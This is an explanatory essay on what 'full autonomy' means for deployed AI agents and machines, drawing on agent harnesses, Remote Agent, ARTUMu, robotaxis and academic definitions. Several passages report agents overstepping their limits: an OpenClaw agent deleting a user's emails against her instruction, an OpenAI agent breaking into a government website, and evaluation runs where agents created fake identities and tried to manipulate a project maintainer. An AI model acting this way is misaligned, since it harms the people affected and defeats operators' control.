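# Has any AI system ever operated with full autonomy, and what would full autonomy mean for deployed software?

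## What the question asks and how deployed AI agents work

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, now usually a large language model, is given a task and uses tools to carry out a series of actions it chooses. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and place orders. HotNews.ro's *Noua promisiune a industriei AI riscă să aducă și mai mult haos* reported that by the autumn of 2026 Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all introduced agents that keep working while the user does something else. People disagree about whether any such system has ever operated with full autonomy, and they may disagree even about the same program.

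The founders of JustPaid, a billing-software startup with nine employees, say they have built an engineering team of seven fully autonomous agents. They say they use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to work out what needs doing and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write the code. Futurism's *Say a Prayer for This Startup That's Replacing Its Developers With OpenClaw* suggests the claim may be bluster for the benefit of customers. Even if the claim is entirely true, a critic could still call the agents merely automated, since JustPaid built them, set them to work on its own product and pays to run them.

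Critics made this argument about Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents only. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), called the bots' posts "more puppetry than autonomy" because people had set up each bot's account and written its prompts. A WBUR commentary (2026) drew the same line between "agentic" and "autonomous" AI. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) agreed that humans had steered the posts but said that agents performing tasks autonomously are "not science fiction".

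The maker and the critic can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether to call it autonomous. The maker uses the word because nobody approved the steps, while the critic objects that somebody set the program up and told it what to do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, defines "autonomy" in a footnote as automation without a human in the loop, "rather than independent volition".

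### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A harness, which is ordinary software wrapped around the model, turns that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lays out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic describes nearly the same one for Claude Code:

1. A user, a schedule or an event such as a new email starts the run. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the task.
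2. The model takes in the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a certain command.
3. The harness executes the request. It can also refuse it, or hold it until a person approves.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool request in it, or when the run hits a limit on the number of passes or on spending.

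Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass, the model requests the test command, which returns three failures. On the second, it requests the contents of two files. On the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, this time with no failures. On the fourth, it only reports the fix, so the loop ends. Nobody told the model which files to open or what to change, but an operator could have stopped it before the edit by capping the run at two passes.

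That run was short, but Bolin notes that a model can make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Without a cap, the model's own output determines when the work ends.

### Where people set limits

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it, gives it its task and can change or stop it. Operators place limits on agents at several layers, and the company that trained the model adds some of its own. A limit here means any restriction, from a written instruction to a technical barrier.

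Training comes first, since it shapes which actions a model tends to request. Anthropic trains Claude to ask a question when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data in which Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The written instructions in the prompt come next. Codex, for example, adds a message describing which folders the model may write to and when it should ask permission.

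Training and instructions can restrain an agent only by influencing what the model produces, so the model may still act against them. In a case reported in Computertrends' *Když AI agenti nejprve jednají a až pak přemýšlí*, a manager at Meta asked OpenClaw to tidy her inbox and told it to check with her before doing anything. It started deleting emails anyway, and she lost hundreds while trying to stop it from another device. Instructions can also get lost in long runs. When a conversation exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions may not survive.

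Tools and credentials are firmer limits because the harness or a third party's server enforces them regardless of what the model outputs. An operator can leave a tool out, block it, or require approval before it runs. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach. But Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so tools from outside servers need their own protections.

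A spending cap can limit either the cost of running the model or the money the agent spends on its task. Claude Code's harness checks the total running cost against the cap only after each model response, so a run can exceed the cap by the cost of one response plus whatever helper agents spend before they stop. For purchases, the payments company Stripe offers tokens, described on its *Agentic commerce* page, that are limited to one seller, one amount and one period of time, and that keep the card details from the agent.

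All of this depends on the hosting account, since an agent runs on a computer that somebody owns or rents. In one of Anthropic's sample deployments, the operator's container (a sealed-off package of software) starts the agent with a single task, allows it 20 passes and exits. The model usually runs elsewhere, on its provider's machines. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could cut off most of the agents.

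Ten of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions, while twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached a rate limit. Developers documented a way to pause or stop twenty of the agents, but documented none for four that run unattended. The review relied on public information and did not test the products, so some agents may have an undocumented kill switch.

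Often no single document records all these limits. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) criticizes current practice for burying decisions about what to delegate, and with what oversight, in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings.

Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve an agent's action before it happens, and "on the loop" when a person watches and can intervene but actions go ahead without approval. Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026 suggest that people move from the first arrangement towards the second as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer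 users, so they were probably still paying attention.

Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a looser standard than human approval of each action. Claude classified the calls and could not see any human review that happened later in the process.

### Four kinds of autonomy in one small shop

"Autonomy" can mean at least four different things.

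Autonomy in action is carrying out steps without a person approving or directing each one. This is the everyday engineering sense, and the glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as "how independently an agent acts without human intervention". Autonomy in goals is deciding what to pursue, not only how to pursue a goal someone else assigned. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) defines autonomy as freedom from outside control combined with the self-generation of goals. Autonomy in permissions is deciding what one may access or do, instead of working within access that others set. Autonomy in resources is obtaining and keeping the computing power, money and accounts one needs to keep running, so that no one else can cut them off.

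An invented example helps distinguish them. A small stationery shop deploys a purchasing agent. Every Monday the harness starts it with the task of keeping the shelves stocked. It can read the stock list and order from one supplier, using a payment token that works only with that supplier and is limited to 500 dollars a week. The owner approves each order by phone and pays for the hosting and the model. In this setup, the agent has none of the four.

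| Kind of autonomy | What would have to change | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The owner turns off the approval step | The task, the supplier, the 500 dollars, who pays for hosting |
| Goals | The agent takes up an aim that nobody gave it | The approval step, the supplier, the 500 dollars, who pays for hosting |
| Permissions | The agent can add suppliers and raise its own ceiling without anyone's consent | The task, the approval step, who pays for hosting |
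| Resources | The agent pays its own way from accounts that nobody else can close, on machines that nobody else can switch off | The task, the approval step, the single supplier |

Autonomy in action is the easy kind to grant. Once the owner changes a setting, the agent may order paper for months without human involvement. A claim like JustPaid's would then be true of the agent, but its spending limit would still prevent it from spending 501 dollars.

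An agent has autonomy in goals when its final goal, the thing it ultimately aims at, is not one its owner supplied. For example, the agent might stop trying to keep the shelves stocked and try to build the largest possible collection of fountain pens. Comparing pack sizes or delaying an order for a week to get a discount doesn't require this kind of autonomy, because these are subgoals, which the agent pursues only as steps towards the goal its owner gave it. An agent could have autonomy in goals even while the owner still approved every order, though the owner would then see odd requests and turn them down.

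If the owner adds a second supplier or raises the budget to 5,000 dollars, the agent can do more, but the owner still decides what it may do. To be autonomous in its permissions, the agent would need to control the access rules themselves, for instance through the administrator's login to the payment account. According to Stripe's documentation, the agent's side of the transaction sets the token's maximum amount and expiry, so the 500-dollar ceiling limits the model only if the shop's own code sets that figure and the model can't change it.

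Running an agent costs money, and someone has to pay. JustPaid's chief technology officer told the Wall Street Journal that he first spent $4,000 a week on his agents and had since reduced that to between $10,000 and $15,000 a month, according to Futurism. If JustPaid stopped paying, the agents would stop. To run without the owner's support, the shop's agent would have to earn an income, hold it where the owner could not reach it, and keep both its server and its access to a model. None of that would give it new aims. A simple reordering script with an income and a server that nobody could switch off would keep trying to buy paper after the shop had closed.

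Writers on agent design already separate some of these kinds of autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the amount of human involvement and the reach of an agent's actions as independent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a program that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision. In that paper's sense, the program has a lot of autonomy, regardless of its power to change its surroundings. In practice, one kind of autonomy can lead to another. An agent that controlled its own permissions could give itself access to the shop's bank account and rent a server with the money. But that would be a further step, and the owner might notice first.

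### What a system can do, may do and has done

Arguments about autonomy also tend to conflate three factual questions: what a system is able to do, what its operator allows it to do, and what it has done.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil rate each agent twice, once for technical ability and once for the autonomy the company authorises. An agent's ability limits how much autonomy is worth authorising, but the company can authorise less. They compare this to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature. In the case they describe, the company deliberately authorised less autonomy for a data-engineering agent than its high ability rating would have allowed. A less able agent may get more autonomy if its scope is narrow enough.

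At the start of 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 45 minutes. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. How much more is unknown, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and the Claude Code figures are the time the model ran.

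Agents can also do more than anyone allowed. In 2026, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the American banks that began restricting agents' access to customers' accounts after some agents appeared to go beyond their users' instructions, HotNews.ro reported. Other agents do less on their own than users suppose. Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo, which sell personal AI assistants, pass the tasks their software can't handle to hired people, according to a CNBC report cited in Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*. IT Brew's *How to define an AI agent* describes "agent-washing", in which vendors sell scripted automation as agentic AI.

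The shop's model might be able to haggle with forty suppliers, but the owner allows it to use only one. To find out whether it ever bought from another, someone would have to check the order history. "Has any AI system ever operated with full autonomy?" is likewise a question about what systems have done, so evidence of what they can do or are allowed to do doesn't answer it.

Answering the question also requires a definition of "full", and there are four main views. The first is that a fully autonomous system runs without human intervention. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale whose top level is a system able to perform all tasks "without oversight or control". The second is that people always grant whatever autonomy a deployed system has, so what matters is whether anyone keeps authority over it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes this test, regardless of where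 the system's goals came from. The third is that a system is fully autonomous only if it chooses its own goals. The fourth is that autonomy has separate parts that vary by degree, so a system can have a lot of one and none of another.

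## The view that full autonomy means running without human intervention

If full autonomy means running without human intervention, fully autonomous systems have existed since at least May 1999, when a program ran a NASA spacecraft for hours at a time without detailed instructions from the ground. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in American cities. On this view, only autonomy in action matters, so it makes no difference that NASA chose the spacecraft's goals or that a company owns the taxis.

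### Definitions based on human involvement

Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways of controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They thought completely autonomous undersea robots were out of reach at the time and favoured adding modest computer assistance to machines that people steered. Their report is best known for a scale of ten levels between full human control and full computer control:

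1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
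7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person.

The stationery shop's purchasing agent is at level 5 because the owner approves every order. If the owner turns off approval and gets a receipt for each order, the agent moves to level 7. A human on the loop can still stop an action at level 6, but from level 7 upwards the person learns of it afterwards or not at all. Even at level 10, somebody has already defined the job, and the scale has no level at which the computer picks a different one. Several later scales for AI agents also rank systems mainly by how much a person is involved.

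SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4, the software does all the driving and can bring the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong, without expecting anyone to take over, but only within its "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker designed it. A Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a typical skilled driver could. The version SAE published with ISO, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, labels Level 4 "high" and Level 5 "full" driving automation. Today's driverless taxis work only in certain places and conditions, so by this standard they are Level 4 and not fully automated.

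SAE also discourages the phrase "autonomous vehicle". The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) explains that even a highly independent vehicle will depend on communication and cooperation with outside entities. This makes it hard to cite the standard as proof that cars are autonomous, although SAE's levels still depend on what the human has to do.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they don't need that person's input to select and engage targets.

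The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold for autonomy. It defines AI systems partly by their "varying levels of autonomy", which its recitals explain as some degree of independence from human involvement. The European Commission's guidance of February 2025 excludes only systems that depend entirely on manual human involvement. A program that produces a recommendation by itself from data a person typed in has enough autonomy to qualify. The Act uses the same measure as the engineers, independence from human involvement, but does not define full autonomy.

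### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. One of them was Remote Agent, a program written by NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The spacecraft was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth when Remote Agent took command of it on 17 May 1999. The team gave the program broad goals, such as finding the spacecraft's position and firing its ion engine whenever practical, instead of detailed instructions.

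On the first day of the test, JPL described Remote Agent as having three parts. The Planner turned general goals into a schedule of detailed activities. The Executive added detail to the schedule and issued commands, such as those to turn the spacecraft or photograph asteroids and stars for navigation. Livingstone monitored the hardware and alerted the Executive when something had gone wrong.

If the camera stopped responding, the Executive would request a quick fix from Livingstone, such as turning the camera off and on again. If that failed, it would have the Planner make a new plan that achieved the same goals using the equipment that still worked. If a problem was too serious for either remedy, the software was designed to wait for help from Earth.

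The team tested this with four simulated faults. On the first day, the camera appeared to be stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using. Less than 24 hours into the experiment, a real fault occurred when Remote Agent started the ion engine but failed to turn it off. The experiment stopped on the afternoon of 18 May, with 70 percent of its objectives met.

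People on the ground now had to find the problem, though Remote Agent helped by listing possible causes. It was a timing error between two parts of the program as they exchanged information. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this error. The scientists judged that they could finish the test safely without fixing it and asked Remote Agent for a new plan. One of Remote Agent's managers said the ground team would have needed days to write one.

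On 21 May, Remote Agent flew the spacecraft for another six hours and dealt with the other three simulated faults. It reactivated an electronics unit that seemed to have failed. It identified a faulty sensor and determined that the device it measured was fine. When a thruster seemed stuck off, it switched to a different set of thrusters. JPL counted all the objectives as met.

This is good evidence of autonomy, even though it comes from the laboratory that helped build the software. Remote Agent chose its own commands and handled faults without step-by-step instructions from the ground. But staff watched throughout and intervened during the week, so it did not meet this definition for the whole week. It apparently did for the six hours on 21 May, unless simulating a fault counts as intervening. Anyone who uses this definition has to specify a period, because the verdict on Remote Agent depends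 on it.

### ARTUMu and the U-2's radar

The Remote Agent team could step in when the engine stayed on. In a 2020 test, the US Air Force deliberately removed that option for one part of an aircraft. *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (Kahn, 2020) reported that a program called ARTUMu controlled the radar and other sensors of a U-2 spy plane on 14 December, while a human pilot flew it. During a simulated missile strike, the radar could search for missiles or help protect the plane, and ARTUMu had the final say.

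Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote that there was "no pilot override". An Air Force spokesman said the designers had left out a manual override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". The lack of an override puts control of the radar at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The Air Force, not ARTUMu, chose what the radar was for. It built ARTUMu from MuZero, an algorithm that the AI company DeepMind had designed to learn games, and trained it on a game about operating the radar. ARTUMu scored points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the U-2 was shot down in the simulation. Roper described ARTUMu as "in command", but he also wrote that the Air Force wasn't ready to create fully autonomous aircraft, because an adversary could too easily trick AI systems of the time into a bad decision. He evidently didn't think that putting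 ARTUMu in command made the plane fully autonomous.

In the exercise, the reconnaissance helped select targets for a missile strike. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who speaks for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, considered it only a small step from there to software that directs lethal action. That is a reason to worry about the test, but ARTUMu controlled only the sensors on one training flight.

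### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

Those were both experiments, whereas driverless taxis are a commercial service. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Its commercial fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 by October, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026), and it was operating in 15 American cities by November, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In July, US regulators cleared certain robotaxis to operate without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

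Waymo's cars do get human help. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software can send a question to a remote assistance centre in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. Somebody there might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. Its software can reject the advice. If the connection fails, Waymo designed the car to find a safe place to pull over.

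Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how this works and how often it happens. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) concluded that every one of them had refused to disclose the frequency. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, would say only that it "varies", in the reply that Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, sent on its behalf. Markey's office published the letters together with Interiano's, and they show that the role of the remote staff differs from company to company:

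| Company | What its remote staff can do | What it disclosed about how often |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give advice that the car can reject. A tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph has never been used outside training | Calls the figures confidential, but says requests per mile have fallen |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path or destination and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | No figure. It withheld some answers as trade secrets |
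| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and give guidance when a car requests it | No figure |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes, that may go beyond its pre-approved behaviour | Says the rate keeps changing and that figures could mislead |
| Aurora | Give advice, which the truck acts on only if it can do so safely | "Varies" |

Waymo also said that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before anyone answers. About 70 remote staff are on duty at any time, or roughly 11,800 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is less than two minutes per ride, even if the staff were never idle, so they can't be secretly driving the cars. But an exchange lasts only seconds, so these figures are compatible with several exchanges on every ride or with one in every twenty rides.

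California is unlikely to settle soon whether robotaxis run without human intervention. Its governor signed a robotaxi law in September 2026, but most of it doesn't take effect until July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists duties to report crashes, obstructions and response times, but not how often remote staff help.

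Whether the taxis run without human intervention also depends on whether advice counts as intervention. Waymo says it doesn't, because the software remains in control, and calls its cars "fully autonomous". SAE's standard has distinguished remote advice from remote driving since 2021, and California's new law makes a similar distinction. May Mobility's arrangement is harder to describe as mere advice. When a person approves a vehicle's proposal to do something outside its pre-approved behaviour, that decision has a human in the loop, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

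Advice can also determine what the car does. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from remote staff and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office cites the case to challenge the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The case suggests that being able to reject advice helps little when the software can't tell that the advice is wrong, but one incident can't show how often advice changes what a car does.

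Whether a system ran without human intervention depends partly on how the task is defined. A car that pulls over when nobody answers its request for help has completed the task alone if the task is to drive safely or else stop safely, but it has failed if the task is to get the passenger to the airport, and it may have needed a person to succeed. SAE's Level 4 requires only the first task. Given Waymo's claim about its requests, many rides have probably finished without human advice, and one such ride would be enough to show that a system has operated with full autonomy under this view. Only the companies have the records that would confirm that such rides took place.

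### A thermostat and a washing machine

The main advantage of this view is that it can be checked. An investigator with a system's logs can see whether a person approved, changed or supplied anything between the start and end of a run, without examining the system's motives or settling what a goal is. The withheld figures on remote assistance make the test harder to apply, but a regulator could demand them.

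One objection to this view is that it makes a thermostat fully autonomous. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns the heating on and off for years without anyone approving its actions. Judged only by the absence of intervention, it has a better record than Remote Agent, which needed help within two days. A defender can exclude the thermostat because it isn't an AI system, but the definition of autonomy itself doesn't exclude it. Remote Agent is impressive because it could plan and diagnose faults, and neither ability is part of the definition. A defender could also consistently accept that thermostats are fully autonomous at controlling the heating, but a buyer or regulator would then learn very little from the term "fully autonomous" about how capable or dangerous a system is.

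The best examples are all narrow, which is a more serious problem. Remote Agent ran one spacecraft for part of a week. ARTUMu controlled a set of sensors. Trading programs buy and sell without approval, but within limits that people set. In October 2026 Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said the service couldn't run later because the company was still working on avoiding pets in the dark, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). A critic can fairly question whether a system that has to stop driving at 11 p.m. is fully autonomous.

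Defenders reply that "full" is always relative to a task, because no person would be autonomous either if autonomy had to cover every task in every condition. People call a washing machine fully automatic even though it doesn't iron the shirts. A human taxi driver who asks a police officer which road is open is still driving the taxi. Even SAE's Level 5 requires a car to manage only the conditions that a typical skilled driver could manage.

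This reply seems right to me about what the word means, but it makes the claim easy to satisfy. Almost any system becomes fully autonomous if its maker shrinks the task until the system no longer needs help. Specifying the task, the conditions and the period beforehand avoids this problem, and the Remote Agent team did roughly that with its list of objectives. On those terms, the answer is still yes for particular tasks over particular periods, but not for full autonomy without such limits.

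Waymo's freeway service shows how much this definition depends on where a system is allowed to operate. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company demonstrates that it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars kept driving themselves on surface streets, so by this definition they were as autonomous there as before the order. The definition applies only after someone has decided where the cars may drive, and it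 doesn't address who makes that decision.

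## The view that people always grant the autonomy

People who hold the second view think no deployed system has ever been fully autonomous, because however long a system runs by itself, somebody gave it its task and access and can take them away. Waymo, for example, chose the cities where its cars drive, and California could take them off its freeways with a single order. On this view, even when Remote Agent performed best, it had only the freedom that NASA gave it.

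People who hold this view can accept that Remote Agent chose its own commands, and so had autonomy in action, but still think that authority matters more. Authority here means who sets a system's permissions and who supplies what it needs to keep running.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) begins by distinguishing two everyday meanings of "autonomy". The first is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, as when a person can live independently. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country.

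The stationery shop's purchasing agent is self-sufficient if it can keep the shelves stocked without help. It is self-directed to the extent that the owner lets it get on with the job. A better model could make the agent more self-sufficient, but it would still need the owner's approval for every order until she changed the setting. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a different problem for each combination:

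| Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | The problem | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Burden on people | The owner checks every order and corrects most of them |
| High | Low | Under-reliance | The agent orders well, but the owner still approves each box of pencils |
| Low | High | Over-trust | The agent orders 4,000 staplers, and nobody notices until they arrive |
| High | High | People don't understand what the machine is doing | The agent delays an order for a good reason, but the staff can't find out why the shelf is empty |

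Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a mistake would have been very expensive, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Zheng and colleagues later made a similar distinction at ExxonMobil between an agent's ability and the autonomy the company authorises. Bradshaw and colleagues add that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine, and only people bear responsibility for the results. If they are right, people always grant a machine its self-directedness.

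They call "autonomous system" a misnomer, partly because no machine or person can perform well in every situation. A home thermostat, for example, wouldn't work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They also point to interdependence. People think of a Navy SEAL as highly autonomous, but he relies on his team, and the team relies on the rest of the Navy and on other units nearby. They acknowledge that NASA designed Remote Agent, another of their examples, to work with people out of the loop, because signals from Earth would arrive too late to deal with urgent problems. But they say that nearly all of the most challenging deployments, such as military drones and disaster robots, have needed human experts in crucial roles.

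The claim that only people delegate authority supports the view that people always grant a machine its autonomy, but Bradshaw and colleagues assert it in a sentence, citing a book that one of them, David Woods, had co-written. Limited competence and interdependence don't support the view. A lost tourist has limited competence, but nobody is in charge of him, and two companies that trade with each other are interdependent, but neither gives the other orders. The paper's conclusion is also milder than its title. Bradshaw and colleagues say that full autonomy, in the simplistic sense in which people usually use the term, is "barely possible", not that it is impossible.

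Their article was a response to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a committee that advises the Pentagon, and they quote it at length. The board wrote that no fully autonomous systems exist, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers", because human operators supervise every autonomous system "at some level" and the software contains the limits that its designers placed on the decisions they delegated to the computer. The board also reported that demand for surveillance had outgrown what the designers of unmanned aircraft planned for, and that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol.

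The board and the article both reject scales like Sheridan and Verplank's as a guide to building autonomous systems. A mission involves many functions at once, and the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change from minute to minute. A drone may navigate by itself while a person decides what it should look at. Such a drone has no single level of autonomy, so it is hard to justify calling the whole drone fully autonomous because one part of its work needs no approval.

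The article and the report are not independent, since Woods also served on the board's task force. The task force thought the Pentagon was making too little use of autonomy, partly because some military leaders imagined computers "taking uncontrolled action", and it wanted to reassure them. The board's later *Summer Study on Autonomy* urged the Pentagon to adopt the technology faster. So the statement that no system is fully autonomous came from people who wanted more autonomy in the armed forces.

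The phrase "at some level" makes the board's claim too broad. An operator who watches a screen all day supervises a drone at some level, but so does a manager who switched on a program last month and hasn't looked at it since. If both count, it's hard to think of an exception. The board also finished gathering its information in October 2011, so its statement isn't evidence of how closely people supervise the agents of 2026.

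### Where the people are

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, tried to support the view with examples. His book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) covers robots and automation in places such as the deep sea and space. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, he called his case "an empirical argument" and said that human judgment and experience temper the machine's autonomy in all of the book's 30 to 40 examples.

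MIT News' *Robots and us* describes projects that aimed for full automation but ended up relying on people. Planners expected the Apollo missions to be fully automated, with the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling many critical functions, including the moon landings. Engineers spent decades trying to build fully automated submersibles, then found that the vehicles were more effective when they had even a little communication with people. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Mindell says the Air Force's Predator drones were meant to fly without any human help but turned out to need hundreds of people to operate.

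Mindell writes, in a passage quoted in Hathaway's review of *Our Robots, Ourselves*, that automation "transforms but does not eliminate" the human involvement a system needs. He would ask where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when, rather than whether a machine is autonomous.

Those questions are useful, but they don't establish that the people will always be there. Mindell chose his examples from extreme environments, where a mission may cost so much that a large crew is a small part of the total. He also co-founded a company that develops technology for human-centred automation. His prediction that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind looks much weaker now that driverless taxis carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week. He could reply that Waymo still has remote staff, but it had only about one on duty for every 43 cars. His claim that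 there is a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network" would also need a very broad definition of those roles to include someone who only gives advice.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio make a more theoretical argument in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). They are willing to call a program autonomous if it settles its course of action while it is running, without human intervention and in response to its surroundings. They imagine a program that buys shares in the best company available. If two companies tie, the designers could have the program ask its user which to buy, choose the older company, choose the one that comes first in the alphabet, or toss a coin. A program that doesn't ask is more autonomous than one that does, but its designers still decided how it would break the tie.

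For Johnson and Verdicchio, an AI system includes the program, the people who launch, monitor and maintain it, and the institutions those people work in. Their example is a military drone that selects its own targets. Its software might even determine when to return to base, but someone still has to decide whether to launch it and in what conditions. A strike counts as an act of war only because governments interpret it as one. Johnson and Verdicchio call overlooking these people "sociotechnical blindness".

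Their definition helps an investigator who wants to know whose decisions led to an accident, but it can't settle whether a system has ever run without people, because it makes people part of every system. Even a program that had escaped all human control would count as one component of an AI system whose human components were missing.

They also make the factual claim that a program stays within the bounds its designers set in the code and the hardware, even when it learns. They cite a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users but never learned to do anything except tweet. They criticise Steve Omohundro on the same grounds. Omohundro, a researcher, had imagined a chess program that breaks into computers to get money and computing power for more chess. They argue that somebody would have to give such a program the instructions and equipment to do this.

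That was a reasonable description of most software in 2017, but it fits current agents badly. An agent with a command-line tool and an internet connection has the tools to do almost anything that can be done from a computer, without anyone writing a separate instruction for each action. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim is still true in the sense that the agent could only use tools it had, but it rules out much less than it used to.

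The title of that article comes from Loris Degioanni, founder and chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Sysdig. He says an agent's autonomy begins with a task, credentials, tools or access that a person gives it, and ends with the guardrails a person puts around it. Within those bounds, he says, "agents ultimately decide how they'll get there".

Degioanni thinks that much of what people call autonomy is agents filling gaps in their instructions. An instruction that seems clear to the person who wrote it can still leave the model with choices to make, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the model is interpreting the instruction or acting on its own. Suppose the stationery shop's owner tells her agent to keep the shelves stocked "whatever it takes". If the agent then opens an account with a second supplier, it may have defied her or taken her literally.

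A finding from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, partly supports him. In 10 of 122 evaluation runs, agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world. AISI said that it had misconfigured some of the tasks, so agents couldn't complete them as intended, and some agents looked for another way. The agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, but the researchers hadn't asked for these actions. The most serious included creating fake identities and trying to manipulate someone who maintained an open-source project.

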